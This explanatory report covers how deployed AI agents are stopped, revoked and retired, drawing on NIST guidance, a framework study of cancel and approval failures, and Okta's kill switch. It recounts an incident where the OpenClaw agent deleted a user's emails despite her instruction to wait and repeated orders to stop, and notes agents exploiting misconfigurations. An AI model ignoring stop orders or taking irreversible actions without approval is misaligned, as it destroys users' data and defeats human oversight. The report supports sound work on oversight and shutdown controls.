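# Deactivating, replacing and withdrawing deployed AI agents

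## What a running agent consists of, and the ways to end it

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act as well as reply in text. It can read mail, query databases, move money or change files, and it chooses its next step based on what it finds. Businesses leave agents running for long periods, often unsupervised. Eventually someone has to end an agent, perhaps because its task is over, it is making mistakes, someone has stolen its password, or its owner has bought a better agent. How to end it depends on which of its parts has to stop, and those parts are usually run by several companies.

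South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), says agents differ from older software because their actions follow from decisions the model makes while it runs. Three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describe an agent in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools and sometimes sub-agents. They use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). The scaffolding, also called the harness, is the software around the model that runs its loop, passes on its tool calls and can interrupt it. A run is one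 execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish or cancellation.

### The parts, and who controls them

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. Every fifteen minutes it opens the support inbox, reads the new requests, looks up the orders, and either pays the money back through the shop's payment provider or hands the case to a person. It calls a second agent to handle photographs of damaged goods. The payment provider collects refunds during the day and pays them out in a nightly batch.

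| Part | In the refund agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads a request and picks the next step | The model provider, which serves the same model to many customers |
| Harness | The program that calls the model and carries out the steps it picks | The shop, or a platform if the shop rents the agent ready-made |
| Host machine | The cloud server on which the harness runs | The shop or the platform, as a cloud provider's customer |
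| Credentials | Secrets that open the model, the inbox and the payment service | The service that issued each one can cancel it; the shop or platform stores it |
| Permissions | "May read orders, may refund up to 200 euros" | The shop's administrators, or a user who granted access to her own account |
| Memory | Notes on past cases and repeat claimants | The shop or the platform |
| Schedules | The fifteen-minute timer | Whoever runs the scheduler |
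| Delegated work | The photo check, and refunds waiting in the nightly batch | The agent or service that accepted the work |
| Registry entry | The record that names the agent, its owner and its tools | The shop's IT department |

A platform here means a service on which agents built or run by other parties depend for a model, accounts, data or instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks the same parts by authority: the human user, the operator who configures the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and finally the tools and services that carry out the action. Each level should hold no more authority than the level above passed down. The model provider has no level of its own, which makes sense for permissions, since it grants none over the shop's money. The omission is awkward when the aim is to stop an agent,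 because a provider that stops serving a model halts every agent that depends on it.

A credential proves to a service that a caller may use it, and permissions determine what the caller may then do. The simplest credential, a fixed API key, works for anyone who holds it, and as Surapani and colleagues point out, the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised copy. Many agents reach their tools through a connector that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The agent signs in to the connector, which then signs in separately to the payment service or the order database. According to South, that second login often relies on custom code. The shop may overlook it, and cutting the agent off from the connector may leave it intact.

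The registry entry is the only part that does nothing to run the agent, so people skip it. As Surapani and colleagues describe it, the entry records an identifier, an owner, an operator, the permitted tools and users, the model, the memory stores, whether the agent may create sub-agents, and when it needs human approval. Someone who has to stop the agent urgently would want most of this information. Surapani and colleagues call an agent with no entry a "shadow agent". The services it calls may receive only a generic key, and the company cannot look up who owns the agent.

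### The stopping acts

The harness can pause or cancel a run. Pausing stops the run between two steps and keeps its state, so the agent can later resume the same refund request where it left off. Cancelling ends the run permanently. Neither affects the agent itself, so if a shop cancels the 10:00 run and does nothing else, a new one will start at 10:15.

An administrator disables an agent by deactivating its identity, the account that represents it in other systems. The agent can then no longer sign in or start new runs, but the administrator can reverse this later. Whether a run already in progress also halts depends on the product.

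Revoking is narrower, because it invalidates a single credential or permission before it expires. If the shop revokes the payment token, the agent can still read the inbox and conclude that a customer is owed money, and it may well still tell her that the money is on the way.

Rotating a key replaces the secret but leaves the identity and its permissions in force. This shuts out a thief who copied the old key, but it does not stop a misbehaving agent, because the agent receives the new key.

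Deprovisioning permanently removes an agent's identity and all its permissions. South treats it as the last step in an agent's life and warns that revoking the current credentials is not enough, since someone could still gain access through an identity left in place. Deprovisioning must also cover every connected system. For this, the white paper suggests SCIM, a protocol that companies already use to create and delete staff accounts across many applications at once. Its extension to agents was still a draft proposal in October 2025.

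Superseding means replacing the agent, or the model behind it, with a successor that takes over its work. The shop might switch to a newer model and keep the harness, the keys and the timer. It might instead build a whole new agent, but starting the new one does not stop the old one. While both hold a payment token, both can answer the same request, and the customer may get her refund twice.

A model provider or platform withdraws a model or an agent by no longer offering it to customers, regardless of any individual customer's preference.

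| Act | What it ends | What it leaves alive |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The current run's next step, until someone resumes it | The run's saved state, the timer, all credentials |
| Cancelling | The current run | The timer and so the next run; all credentials; perhaps a photo check already under way |
| Disabling | New sign-ins and new runs | Permissions and memory, ready for a return; perhaps the run in progress |
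| Revoking the payment token | New refunds through that token | The harness, the inbox access, every other token |
| Rotating the payment key | Use of the old key | The agent, with the same permissions and a new key |
| Superseding | The old agent's role, once the shop takes its work away | Any old key or timer that nobody removed |
| Withdrawing the model | Every customer's calls to that model | The harness, timer, credentials and permissions |
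| Deprovisioning | The identity and its permissions, wherever the removal arrives | The process on the host machine; any system the removal did not reach; sub-agents with identities of their own |

Nothing in this table stops refunds that are already in the nightly batch. The payment provider has accepted the order and will pay at midnight, whatever has happened to the agent since. An action that happens after the operator has been told the run stopped is an orphaned effect. Only the payment provider can still prevent this one, either by cancelling the order or by checking at the time of payment whether the permission behind it is still valid. A check that refuses everything ordered under a withdrawn permission is called a fence.

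Strictly, deactivating an agent means ending its ability to act, including through work it has queued, scheduled or delegated. None of the measures in the table does this alone. For the refund agent, the shop would have to disable the identity, cancel the current run, remove the timer, revoke each token, stop the photo agent and ask the payment provider about the batch. Vendors and lawmakers use "kill switch" for almost any control that stops an agent immediately, so a buyer who sees the term on a feature list still has to ask which of these steps it covers.

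### Compared with a program, and with an employee

Ending a conventional program mostly means stopping its process, though large business systems also leave jobs in queues, and South grants that some agent behaviour resembles that of any remote workload. But a programmer can usually tell from the code which queues a conventional program writes to. An agent picks its tools while it runs, and it may have gained access to more of them since it was approved. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments without any new code. The list of things to stop therefore has to come from a log of what the agent did, and it will be incomplete if the log is. In a report on a May 2026 workshop, quoted by MeriTalk, NIST warns that incident-response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations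 apply them to AI.

Offboarding an employee is the closer comparison, and the SCIM proposal borrows from it. An employee's accounts close when personnel records show a leaving date. Surapani and colleagues consider revocation harder for agents, and their list of triggers shows why, since an agent could meet several of them in an afternoon, whereas a person leaves a job once. The triggers include a finished task, a cancelled workflow, the removal of a tool, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential, tampering with the agent's memory, an abnormal pattern of calls, and prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, to redirect it).

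Unlike employees, agents also often use someone else's account. When an agent acts through a person's login, South notes, the logs often show its calls as if the person had made them. If the refund agent uses a customer service clerk's login, the shop has no separate agent account to disable. Blocking the agent locks the clerk out, and when the clerk resigns, refunds stop unless somebody keeps her account open. The white paper recommends against tying an agent's management to a single user and recommends providing a way to transfer ownership.

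NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to build their controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. A refund agent running on a modest model is probably less of a concern. Still, the advice counts against any shutdown that relies on the agent not noticing a key someone forgot to revoke.

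### The NIST provisions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is the best-known official text on the subject, though it predates most of today's agents. It is "intended for voluntary use", and NIST is now revising it. The relevant provisions are set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). MANAGE 2.4 calls for working mechanisms, and for assigned and understood responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission and phase out AI systems safely and "in a manner that does not increase risks". GOVERN 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, which organisations need in order to apply the other two provisions.

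MANAGE 2.4 specifies an outcome but no method or deadline. According to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by a US privacy group, the accompanying suggested action covers decisions about components as well as whole systems. That suits agents, since withdrawing one tool is often the sensible first step. The half of the provision about responsibilities fits them less well. In the refund example, stopping the agent completely requires action by the shop, the payment provider and perhaps a platform, and no text divides the responsibility among them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

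NIST's *Govern*, the companion guidance on GOVERN 1.7, cautions that indiscriminately terminating or deleting a system may itself raise an organisation's risk, because other systems may depend on it, regulations may require its data to be kept, and investigators may want to examine it later. The guidance suggests that a decommissioning policy cover all three concerns, along with business continuity and migration to a replacement.

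### Registered, active, suspended, retired

These worries about deletion are a reason to give an agent more settings than on and off. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity. In the shop, a registered agent has an entry, an owner and a list of permitted tools, but does not yet act. An active agent handles refunds. A suspended agent may not act, but the shop keeps everything it would need to bring the agent back. A retired agent will not return, but its record remains.

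They say the scheme keeps revocation separate from deletion to preserve the audit trail. Suppose a customer disputes a refund from March. The shop needs to show which agent made the decision, on whose authority and under what limits. If someone deleted the agent's identity in April, the log may still hold an identifier, but there is no record of what it referred to.

Suspending an agent also does less harm than deleting it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. An abnormal pattern of calls may mean that an attacker has taken over the agent, or that customers are returning their Christmas purchases. If the cause is returns, a shop that suspended the agent has some late refunds, while one that deleted it has to rebuild it. NIST, NSA and CISA also assume such an intermediate state. Their response stage covers collecting evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity. In the recovery stage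 that follows, operators should verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes.

South seems to take the opposite view, demanding that deprovisioning leave the agent and its entitlements "irrevocably purged". The two positions are compatible if the purge removes everything that lets the agent act but keeps the description of what it was. NIST takes roughly this position when it allows companies to keep decommissioned systems in the inventory, beside the active ones, for a set period. However, its guidance includes usernames and passwords in the material that a company may have to preserve to understand or run a retired system. A password that still opens the payment service is a live credential, so the shop should revoke it before archiving it.

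Only some of the stopping acts move an agent between the four states. Pausing, cancelling and rotating leave it active, disabling suspends it, and deprovisioning retires it. Superseding an agent should also retire it, but that takes a separate decision, which is easy to put off once the new agent works. The old agent can then stay suspended for months with its permissions intact, and anyone with administrator rights can switch it back on.

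## Stopping a single run: what cancel, pause and timeout do in six agent frameworks

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that she could not stop an agent from deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions by chat. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had handled a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks before she connected it to her main one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

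Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Summer Yue's screenshots on his weblog. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed every process on the machine. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says more mildly that the agent "tried to delete" them. All these accounts are based on Yue's own posts.

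Yue blamed compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the harness compresses the older part. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the instruction to wait got lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a follow-up in which she said she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Either cause could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why three orders to stop had no effect.

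### Why typing "stop" may not stop anything

When a user types a message into a chat, the harness adds it to the conversation as text, and the model reads it at the next call along with its earlier instructions and the output of the last command. The model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. It may also see the message late if the harness is busy with a long command. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for version 2026.9.2 still describe the ability to correct ongoing work before the model finishes its response as a new feature, available to users of one model over certain connections.

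The harness recognises a cancel command and ends the loop itself, without passing the command to the model. OpenClaw seems to have had such a command when Yue needed one. Judging by the tests in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a message with only the word "stop" already worked, and the developers then added "stop openclaw". If so, her last message reached the model as conversation because the harness didn't recognise "stop" with an extra word.

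The change went into version 2026.2.24-beta.1. The release notes list new stop phrases in several languages, along with an exact "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of the phrases are Yue's word for word, although her name does not appear in the notes. The phrase still has to be the whole message. This is sensible, since a user who writes "stop archiving the newsletters" does not want to end the run. But it means that someone in a panic has to hit on a listed phrase, a problem that a stop button would avoid.

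If a harness treats certain words as commands, it also has to check who sent them. The refund agent reads customers' emails, so if its harness treated "please stop" in an email as a command, any customer could halt the shop's refunds. The harness should accept stop commands only through a channel that identifies the sender.

Killing the process, as Yue did, bypasses both the model and the harness, but it may not end the task permanently. According to OpenClaw's September release notes, eligible interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but after an emergency stop the user should check whether the killed task is eligible before switching the agent back on.

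### Products with no documented stop

OpenClaw's users could look up how to stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including information on emergency stops. According to a ZDNET article excerpted in beSpacific's *MIT*, the index found that many of these agents have no documented way to shut down a rogue bot.

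Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. They wrote "None found" where they found no information and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent, so some of these products may have an undocumented stop button. A company choosing an agent cannot count on that, and asking the developer may not help. Staufer and colleagues gave all 30 developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four replied with substantive comments. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries.

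The AI Agent Index website, which still presented the 2025 edition as current in June 2026, places browser agents at the top two of five autonomy levels. At those levels the user only approves actions or watches, so much of their remaining control is the ability to stop the run.

### Four expectations, tested without a model

Where a product does have a stop button, the next thing to know is what the button halts. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined this for six open-source frameworks, the software libraries from which developers build a harness. He wrote down what an operator would reasonably expect:

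1. While a run waits for a person's approval, none of the actions that the approval is meant to control takes place.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes place.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, it does not repeat an action it has already completed.
4. Once the operator learns that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, no further action of that run takes place.

An action counts as done once the tool can no longer undo it, for example when it hands over an email for delivery.

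No vendor explicitly promised these four things, and a maintainer could object that Khan is holding the software to his own standard. He calls the failures a "contract mismatch" and leaves it to maintainers to say which of them are bugs. He bases the standard on the names of the controls and the vendors' wording. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole workflow, but only one branch pauses. He found no framework whose documentation warns that neighbouring actions continue during an approval pause. The standard seems fair on this point, because a clerk who clicks "Reject" will assume that the action did not happen.

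The tests use no language model. Each is a tiny workflow in which ordinary functions stand in for the agent's steps, and an "action" only adds a line to a log. The log shows when each action happened and how often. Khan defined failure in advance, so every test ends in a yes or a no. Because no model is involved, the results don't depend on chance, and the failures come from the harness software. A better-behaved model may trigger them less often but cannot fix them. Tests of this kind show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is, which Khan measured separately.

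| Framework and version | Approval pause | Rejection | Resuming | Cancellation | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for Python 1.2.7 | Fails | Fails | Repeats the action | Fails for tools on a worker thread; works for asynchronous tools | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails for tools on a worker thread | Works |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails for tools on a worker thread; works for asynchronous tools | Fails |
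| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails for tools on a worker thread; works for asynchronous tools | Works for asynchronous tools; refuses to set a time limit on others |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before the action | No approval before the action | Not tested | Fails for tools on a worker thread | Reports the timeout late, after the action |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Fails | Fails | Repeats the action | Fails | Fails |

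None of the six frameworks met every expectation. The five that can ask for approval before an action all failed the first two tests. These five include only four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run, so it has no pause to test. Khan repeated the tests in at least three computing environments and got the same result each time.

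### How a cancelled run completes its action

Suppose a clerk at the online shop cancels the refund agent's run just as it is about to pay somebody.

1. The model has picked the refund, and the harness has started the payment tool on a worker thread, a strand of the program that runs beside the main loop. Many tools run this way because they have to wait for an outside service, and the main loop would otherwise freeze while they wait.
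2. The clerk presses cancel. The main loop stops waiting for the thread, marks the run as cancelled and tells her so.
3. The thread carries on, because Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside. It sends the payment order, and the customer gets her money after the clerk has read that the run stopped.

The payment is an orphaned effect. Every framework in which Khan could set up this situation produced one, except when the tool was written in Python's asynchronous style. Such a tool returns control to the main loop whenever it has to wait, and a cancellation can reach it then. It stopped cleanly in all three frameworks where Khan tried this. LangGraph.js accepts a request to abort, but JavaScript cannot interrupt this kind of work once it has started, so the action goes ahead.

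So whether the cancel button works depends on how the payment tool is written, which the clerk cannot see. Khan ranks this failure below the approval failures because it lets through only the action already in progress. That seems about right for a refund capped at 200 euros, but less so if the action deletes a customer database. Work that the run has already delegated to other services is a larger problem, because cancelling inside one framework does not stop it.

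A timeout cancels a run when a time limit expires, and it can fail in the same way as other cancellations. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, as developers commonly do. The program reported a timeout, but the action still happened afterwards. CrewAI has a time limit, but it reports the timeout only after the late work is finished, so the caller waits past the deadline and the action still happens.

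OpenAI's framework has the most useful response. If a developer tries to put a time limit on a tool that the framework cannot interrupt, it rejects the limit when she sets the tool up. She learns about the problem while writing the program, so the clerk doesn't have to discover it during an emergency.

### How an action gets past an approval pause

Khan considers the approval failure the most serious because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. Suppose the model requests two things in one step, a refund that needs the clerk's approval and an email telling the customer that her money is on the way. The harness starts both at the same time. The refund branch pauses at the approval gate, but the email branch has no gate, so the email goes out. When the clerk reviews the claim and rejects it as fraudulent, the shop has already promised the customer a refund in writing.

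To test which actions a pause holds back, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate and between one and three actions. LangGraph runs everything that is ready in the same round, and a pause takes effect only when the round is over. All 577 actions that shared a round with the gate took place during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in a later round did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own path. A developer can therefore hold back the email by putting it after the gate as well, though the workflow will be somewhat slower because the two steps no longer run in parallel.

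The clerk could not stop the neighbouring action by answering faster, because it finishes before the harness returns control to any program that could deliver her answer. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action went through every time. When he replaced the log entry with a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection, even though a script sent the rejection faster than a person would.

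Resuming after approval also goes wrong in both versions of LangGraph, because they restart the interrupted step from its beginning. If that step issues a voucher and then asks for approval of the refund, it issues a second voucher when the clerk approves. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, so a careful developer can plan for it. The other three frameworks that Khan tested on this point keep a record of completed work and do not repeat it.

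### How often it happens with real models

An approval gate fails in this way only if something else runs at the same time, and in many agents that depends on whether the model makes several requests in parallel. Khan ran four live models 300 times each on LangGraph. An action took place during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B and 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's model had no failures because it never made a parallel request. Whenever a model did make one, the action took place during the pause. The same tasks with GPT-4o produced 121 failures in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

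These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Khan wrote the tasks himself, and for the live runs he chose the three most likely to trigger the failure. The test workflow also put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. The results from the random workflows suggest that if a shop put the pause directly before the payment, the refund itself would have waited and only the actions running in parallel with it would have gone ahead. Khan grants that a failure after every parallel request was largely predictable from how the framework schedules its work. How often models make such requests is uncertain.

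The models rarely did this on tasks he had not written. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, and recorded 71 batches of requests that included an action a business would want to approve. None combined such an action with a harmless lookup, as the models had done on his own tasks. GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions into a single batch in 9 of its 52 cases, and Claude never did. Both models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

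The type of task matters, however. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that plainly consist of two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. He picked the jobs for that property, but such jobs are not unusual. Paying a refund and writing to the customer about it is one example. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions.

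Khan also searched public bug trackers and found 13 reports from other people about failures in these controls. One describes a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. Five concern missing support for several approvals at once, but none of those describes an action going ahead while someone was still deciding. The evidence therefore supports calling this gap "latent", as Khan does, but nothing stronger. Operators may not have noticed it happening, a possibility Khan mentions but does not rely on, or such actions may be rare.

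All of this comes from a preprint by one independent researcher. The failures in the table are the strongest evidence, because anyone can rerun the tests without access to a model. They apply to the versions tested, and maintainers may have fixed some of them since. The rates with live models are weaker evidence, and two of the four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. The study excludes closed, vendor-hosted platforms because outsiders cannot install and instrument them.

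### Would a sturdier engine help?

Developers who read the table may consider moving to a durable-execution engine, which keeps a journal of completed steps so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan ran the tests on Temporal, the engine people suggest most often, and it solved one of the problems. It did not repeat a completed action, even when he forced it to rebuild a workflow from its full history.

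The other weaknesses remained. An action running in parallel with an approval step took place while the workflow was waiting, and the later rejection did not undo it. A tool could finish its work after the caller had seen the timeout. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly signal to Temporal that they are still running, because Temporal delivers the cancellation through these exchanges, called heartbeats. A tool without a heartbeat finished its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled.

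Khan does not say this contradicts Temporal's documentation, which states that cancellation needs the tool's cooperation and never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others. He still recommends this kind of engine for new systems. Moving an existing agent to one means rewriting its control flow, and the approval problem would remain.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that when branches run in parallel and a gate pauses only its own branch, a developer must either make every branch with consequences wait for the gate, which gives up the parallelism, or accept that some action can take effect despite the pause. His solution is a separate component that allows or blocks each action just before it leaves the system. A framework could include such a component, but Khan built his as an independent program, SoundGate, so that operators need not wait for every framework to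 change.

Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the run's identity, a key that names the action (say, the refund for a particular order) and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate blocks the action if someone has cancelled the run, if the same action has already gone through, or if a person has rejected it. If the action still needs approval, SoundGate holds it. Otherwise SoundGate releases it, and the tool may act only after a release. SoundGate therefore blocks the payment when the cancelled run's worker thread requests it. If SoundGate released the payment before the clerk pressed cancel, it still goes out.

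The check against repeats works only if a resumed run gives the refund the same key as before, so a framework that generates a new identifier for each attempt would defeat it.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs let an action through during the pause, and it blocked every failure Khan had found in the six frameworks. To check that it let legitimate work pass, he ran 20 retail episodes from τ-bench with approval given immediately. All 20 consequential actions went through, at a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds, but the trial was small and Khan wrote the tool himself. He checked the core logic more thoroughly than most do, using mathematical proofs about a model of it and 12 million random operations to compare that model with the real program. In the process he found and fixed two defects, one of which could have released the same action twice.

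The gate works only if every action passes through it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool keeps acting as before, without warning. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but Khan concedes that the main effort is finding every tool in a large codebase. On Linux, an operator can enforce the condition by blocking the tools' network access except to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which someone will notice. Tools that act by changing shared files or memory need further restrictions.

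When the gate breaks down, every action behind it stops. Late refunds are tolerable, but a business with more urgent actions might not accept the delay. The gate also cannot stop anything it has already released, such as a refund in the payment provider's nightly batch.

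## Switching off one agent's identity: Okta and the commercial kill switches

An operator who cannot control access at every tool can still stop an agent from signing in. The program keeps running, but the services it depends on should no longer accept it. Several companies now sell this as a kill switch. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, has published enough detail about its version to show what happens after an administrator uses it.

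### Three things to disable

In its overview of Okta for AI Agents, Okta advertises an "instant kill switch" and containment across every system. In a datasheet, Okta (2026) claims only that deactivating an agent prevents new token requests and future authorizations, and its support site's instructions for administrators match this. The switch has no automatic trigger, so an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then gets no new tokens, but those it already holds work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

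When an administrator disables an agent's record, the agent keeps its owners, credentials and sign-on settings, according to Okta's guide to status types. Okta's developer page *AI agents* adds that an inactive agent cannot authenticate or connect to resources. A stolen key is therefore useless while the agent is inactive, but it will presumably work again once someone reactivates the agent, so the administrator should replace the key first.

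An administrator cannot stop an agent by removing its credential. Okta's *Update AI agents* explains that Okta does not let administrators delete or deactivate an agent's only active credential. They can add a second credential and then remove the first, but this only rotates the credentials, and the agent keeps running.

Many companies build agents on someone else's platform and import them into Okta. An administrator cannot delete an imported agent in Okta. She can delete one that she registered by hand, but this removes it only from Okta, not from the application where it was built.

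The support page, which is undated but was online by June 2026, lists automatic triggers as a plan. Okta does not seem to have delivered them since. Neither Okta's (2026) production release notes of 12 November nor the September to November entries in Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Okta's announcements, mention them. One November entry describes a new, related but narrower way to revoke sessions of agents that serve a company's customers. On the support page, Okta advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff to follow.

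### How the agent gets its tokens

Okta's agents use OAuth, the common standard for giving software limited access to a service without handing it a password. When the refund agent works on a clerk's behalf, it goes through four steps:

1. The clerk signs in to the application linked to the agent, and Okta issues an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent sends this statement to Okta's central authorization server and proves its own identity with a private key. It receives an ID-JAG, a signed note that lets it request access for her.
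3. The agent takes the note to the authorization server that protects the order database and exchanges it for an access token.
4. The agent attaches the access token to every call it makes to the database.

OAuth systems often issue a refresh token along with the access token. The access token typically lasts minutes or hours, while the refresh token may last for weeks. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token without anyone signing in again.

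The three things an administrator disables correspond to the first three steps, which probably explains why Okta asks for all of them. Disabling the third, the authorization server, may affect other agents too. Releasebot reports that since October 2026 customers have been able to put several tool connectors behind one authorization server. If the refund agent shares its server with a stock-control agent, disabling the server would presumably cut off both. Okta's support page does not mention this, so the shop should find out which agents share a server before it needs the kill switch.

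The delay occurs because the fourth step does not involve Okta. An access token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text that contains the agent's identity, its permissions and an expiry time. The database verifies the signature with a stored public key, checks the expiry time and answers the call without contacting Okta, so it still accepts a disabled agent's token. Developers like this arrangement because it is fast and the database keeps working when the login system is down.

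A smaller product from GDP Labs has the same gap as Okta's. Its documentation, *Agent Lifecycle*, describes a command labelled "permanent kill switch" that permanently revokes an agent but leaves its existing tokens valid until they expire.

### What revocation adds

RFC 7009, an internet standard from 2013, lets software request that a token be cancelled by sending it back to the authorization server. Servers that follow the standard must support this for refresh tokens, and the standard recommends it for access tokens. This works well when a user logs out of an app, but it is awkward for stopping a rogue agent, because the request has to come from the software that received the token, and the administrator may not have a copy. Vendors therefore often give administrators a separate revocation command. With either method, the authorization server marks the token as invalid, but a database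 that never checks with that server will still accept it.

RFC 7662 defines introspection, in which the database sends each token it receives to the authorization server, and the server replies whether the token is still active. This blocks a disabled agent, provided that the database checks at the moment of the action. However, every call requires an extra request, and an outage at the authorization server also stops the database. Many developers reduce the number of requests by caching each answer for a few minutes, during which a revoked token still works.

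Under the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a specification from the OpenID Foundation, the login system instead sends a message, such as a notice that it has revoked a session, to every service that subscribes. The database can then keep its fast local check and refuse the agent once the message arrives. This works only if the database's developers have subscribed and written the code that ends access, which a shop cannot arrange for a service that somebody else runs.

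With all of these mechanisms, the administrator still has to deal with each service's tokens separately. Global Token Revocation, a draft by Aaron Parecki of Okta, is meant to remove that work. The login system sends a service one request that names an account, and the service revokes every token it has issued for that account. Parecki wrote the draft for human users. If a service knows the refund agent only through a clerk's account, the request would log out the clerk too.

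Okta uses this method for a feature called Universal Logout. In an announcement of its plans for agents, Okta claims that the feature can "instantly revoke all access tokens" when an agent strays from its task. According to the support page, however, tokens outlive deactivation, and the administrator has to revoke them explicitly. Universal Logout may be one way of doing so, which would reconcile the two statements, though Okta does not connect them. The feature also depends on support from each application, which is being added one application at a time. For example, according to the release notes of 12 November, an application called Suppleo "now supports Universal Logout".

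An organization that can't count on any of this can shorten the lifetime of its access tokens. If an agent renews its token only when the old one expires, and an administrator disables the agent at a random moment, it keeps its access for half a token lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for one-hour tokens and two and a half minutes for five-minute tokens. With shorter lifetimes, the agent has to renew more often, and a brief outage of the login system will interrupt it sooner.

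### An agent disabled at 10:00

Suppose the refund agent holds three credentials. It reads orders with a one-hour access token that Okta issued at 9:50, and it pays customers with a fixed API key from the payment provider. It stores photos of damaged goods through a cloud service account, an account that a cloud provider offers for software. At 10:00 an administrator disables all three components in Okta and does nothing else.

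| Credential | What it opens | When it stops working | What would stop it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token issued at 9:50 | The order database | 10:50 | Revocation, if the database uses introspection or acts on a signal |
| Fixed API key | The payment service | It doesn't | Revoking the key at the payment provider |
| Cloud service account | The photograph store | It doesn't | Disabling the account at the cloud provider |

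The timer runs on the shop's server, so the harness starts again at 10:15, 10:30 and 10:45. If it signs in for each run, the 10:15 run fails at the first order lookup. If it reuses its token until the token expires, a common way to save time, all three runs pay refunds as usual.

At 11:00 the agent can no longer look up an order, but it can still pay. A careful developer will have made the harness stop when a lookup fails. If the developer left that decision to the model, it might accept the customer's claim about what he bought. A half-finished deactivation can therefore make the agent more dangerous than it was before the deactivation began, because it can still pay out money but has lost the information it used to check claims.

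Revoking the access token at 10:01 has no effect if the database checks tokens locally. If the database uses introspection for every call, the token stops working at 10:01. If it stores the answers for five minutes, the token stops working by 10:06 at the latest. Neither measure affects the API key or the cloud account, because Okta did not issue them. The administrator has to disable the key with the payment provider and the account with the cloud provider. Even then, temporary tokens the cloud provider has already issued for the account may keep working for a while.

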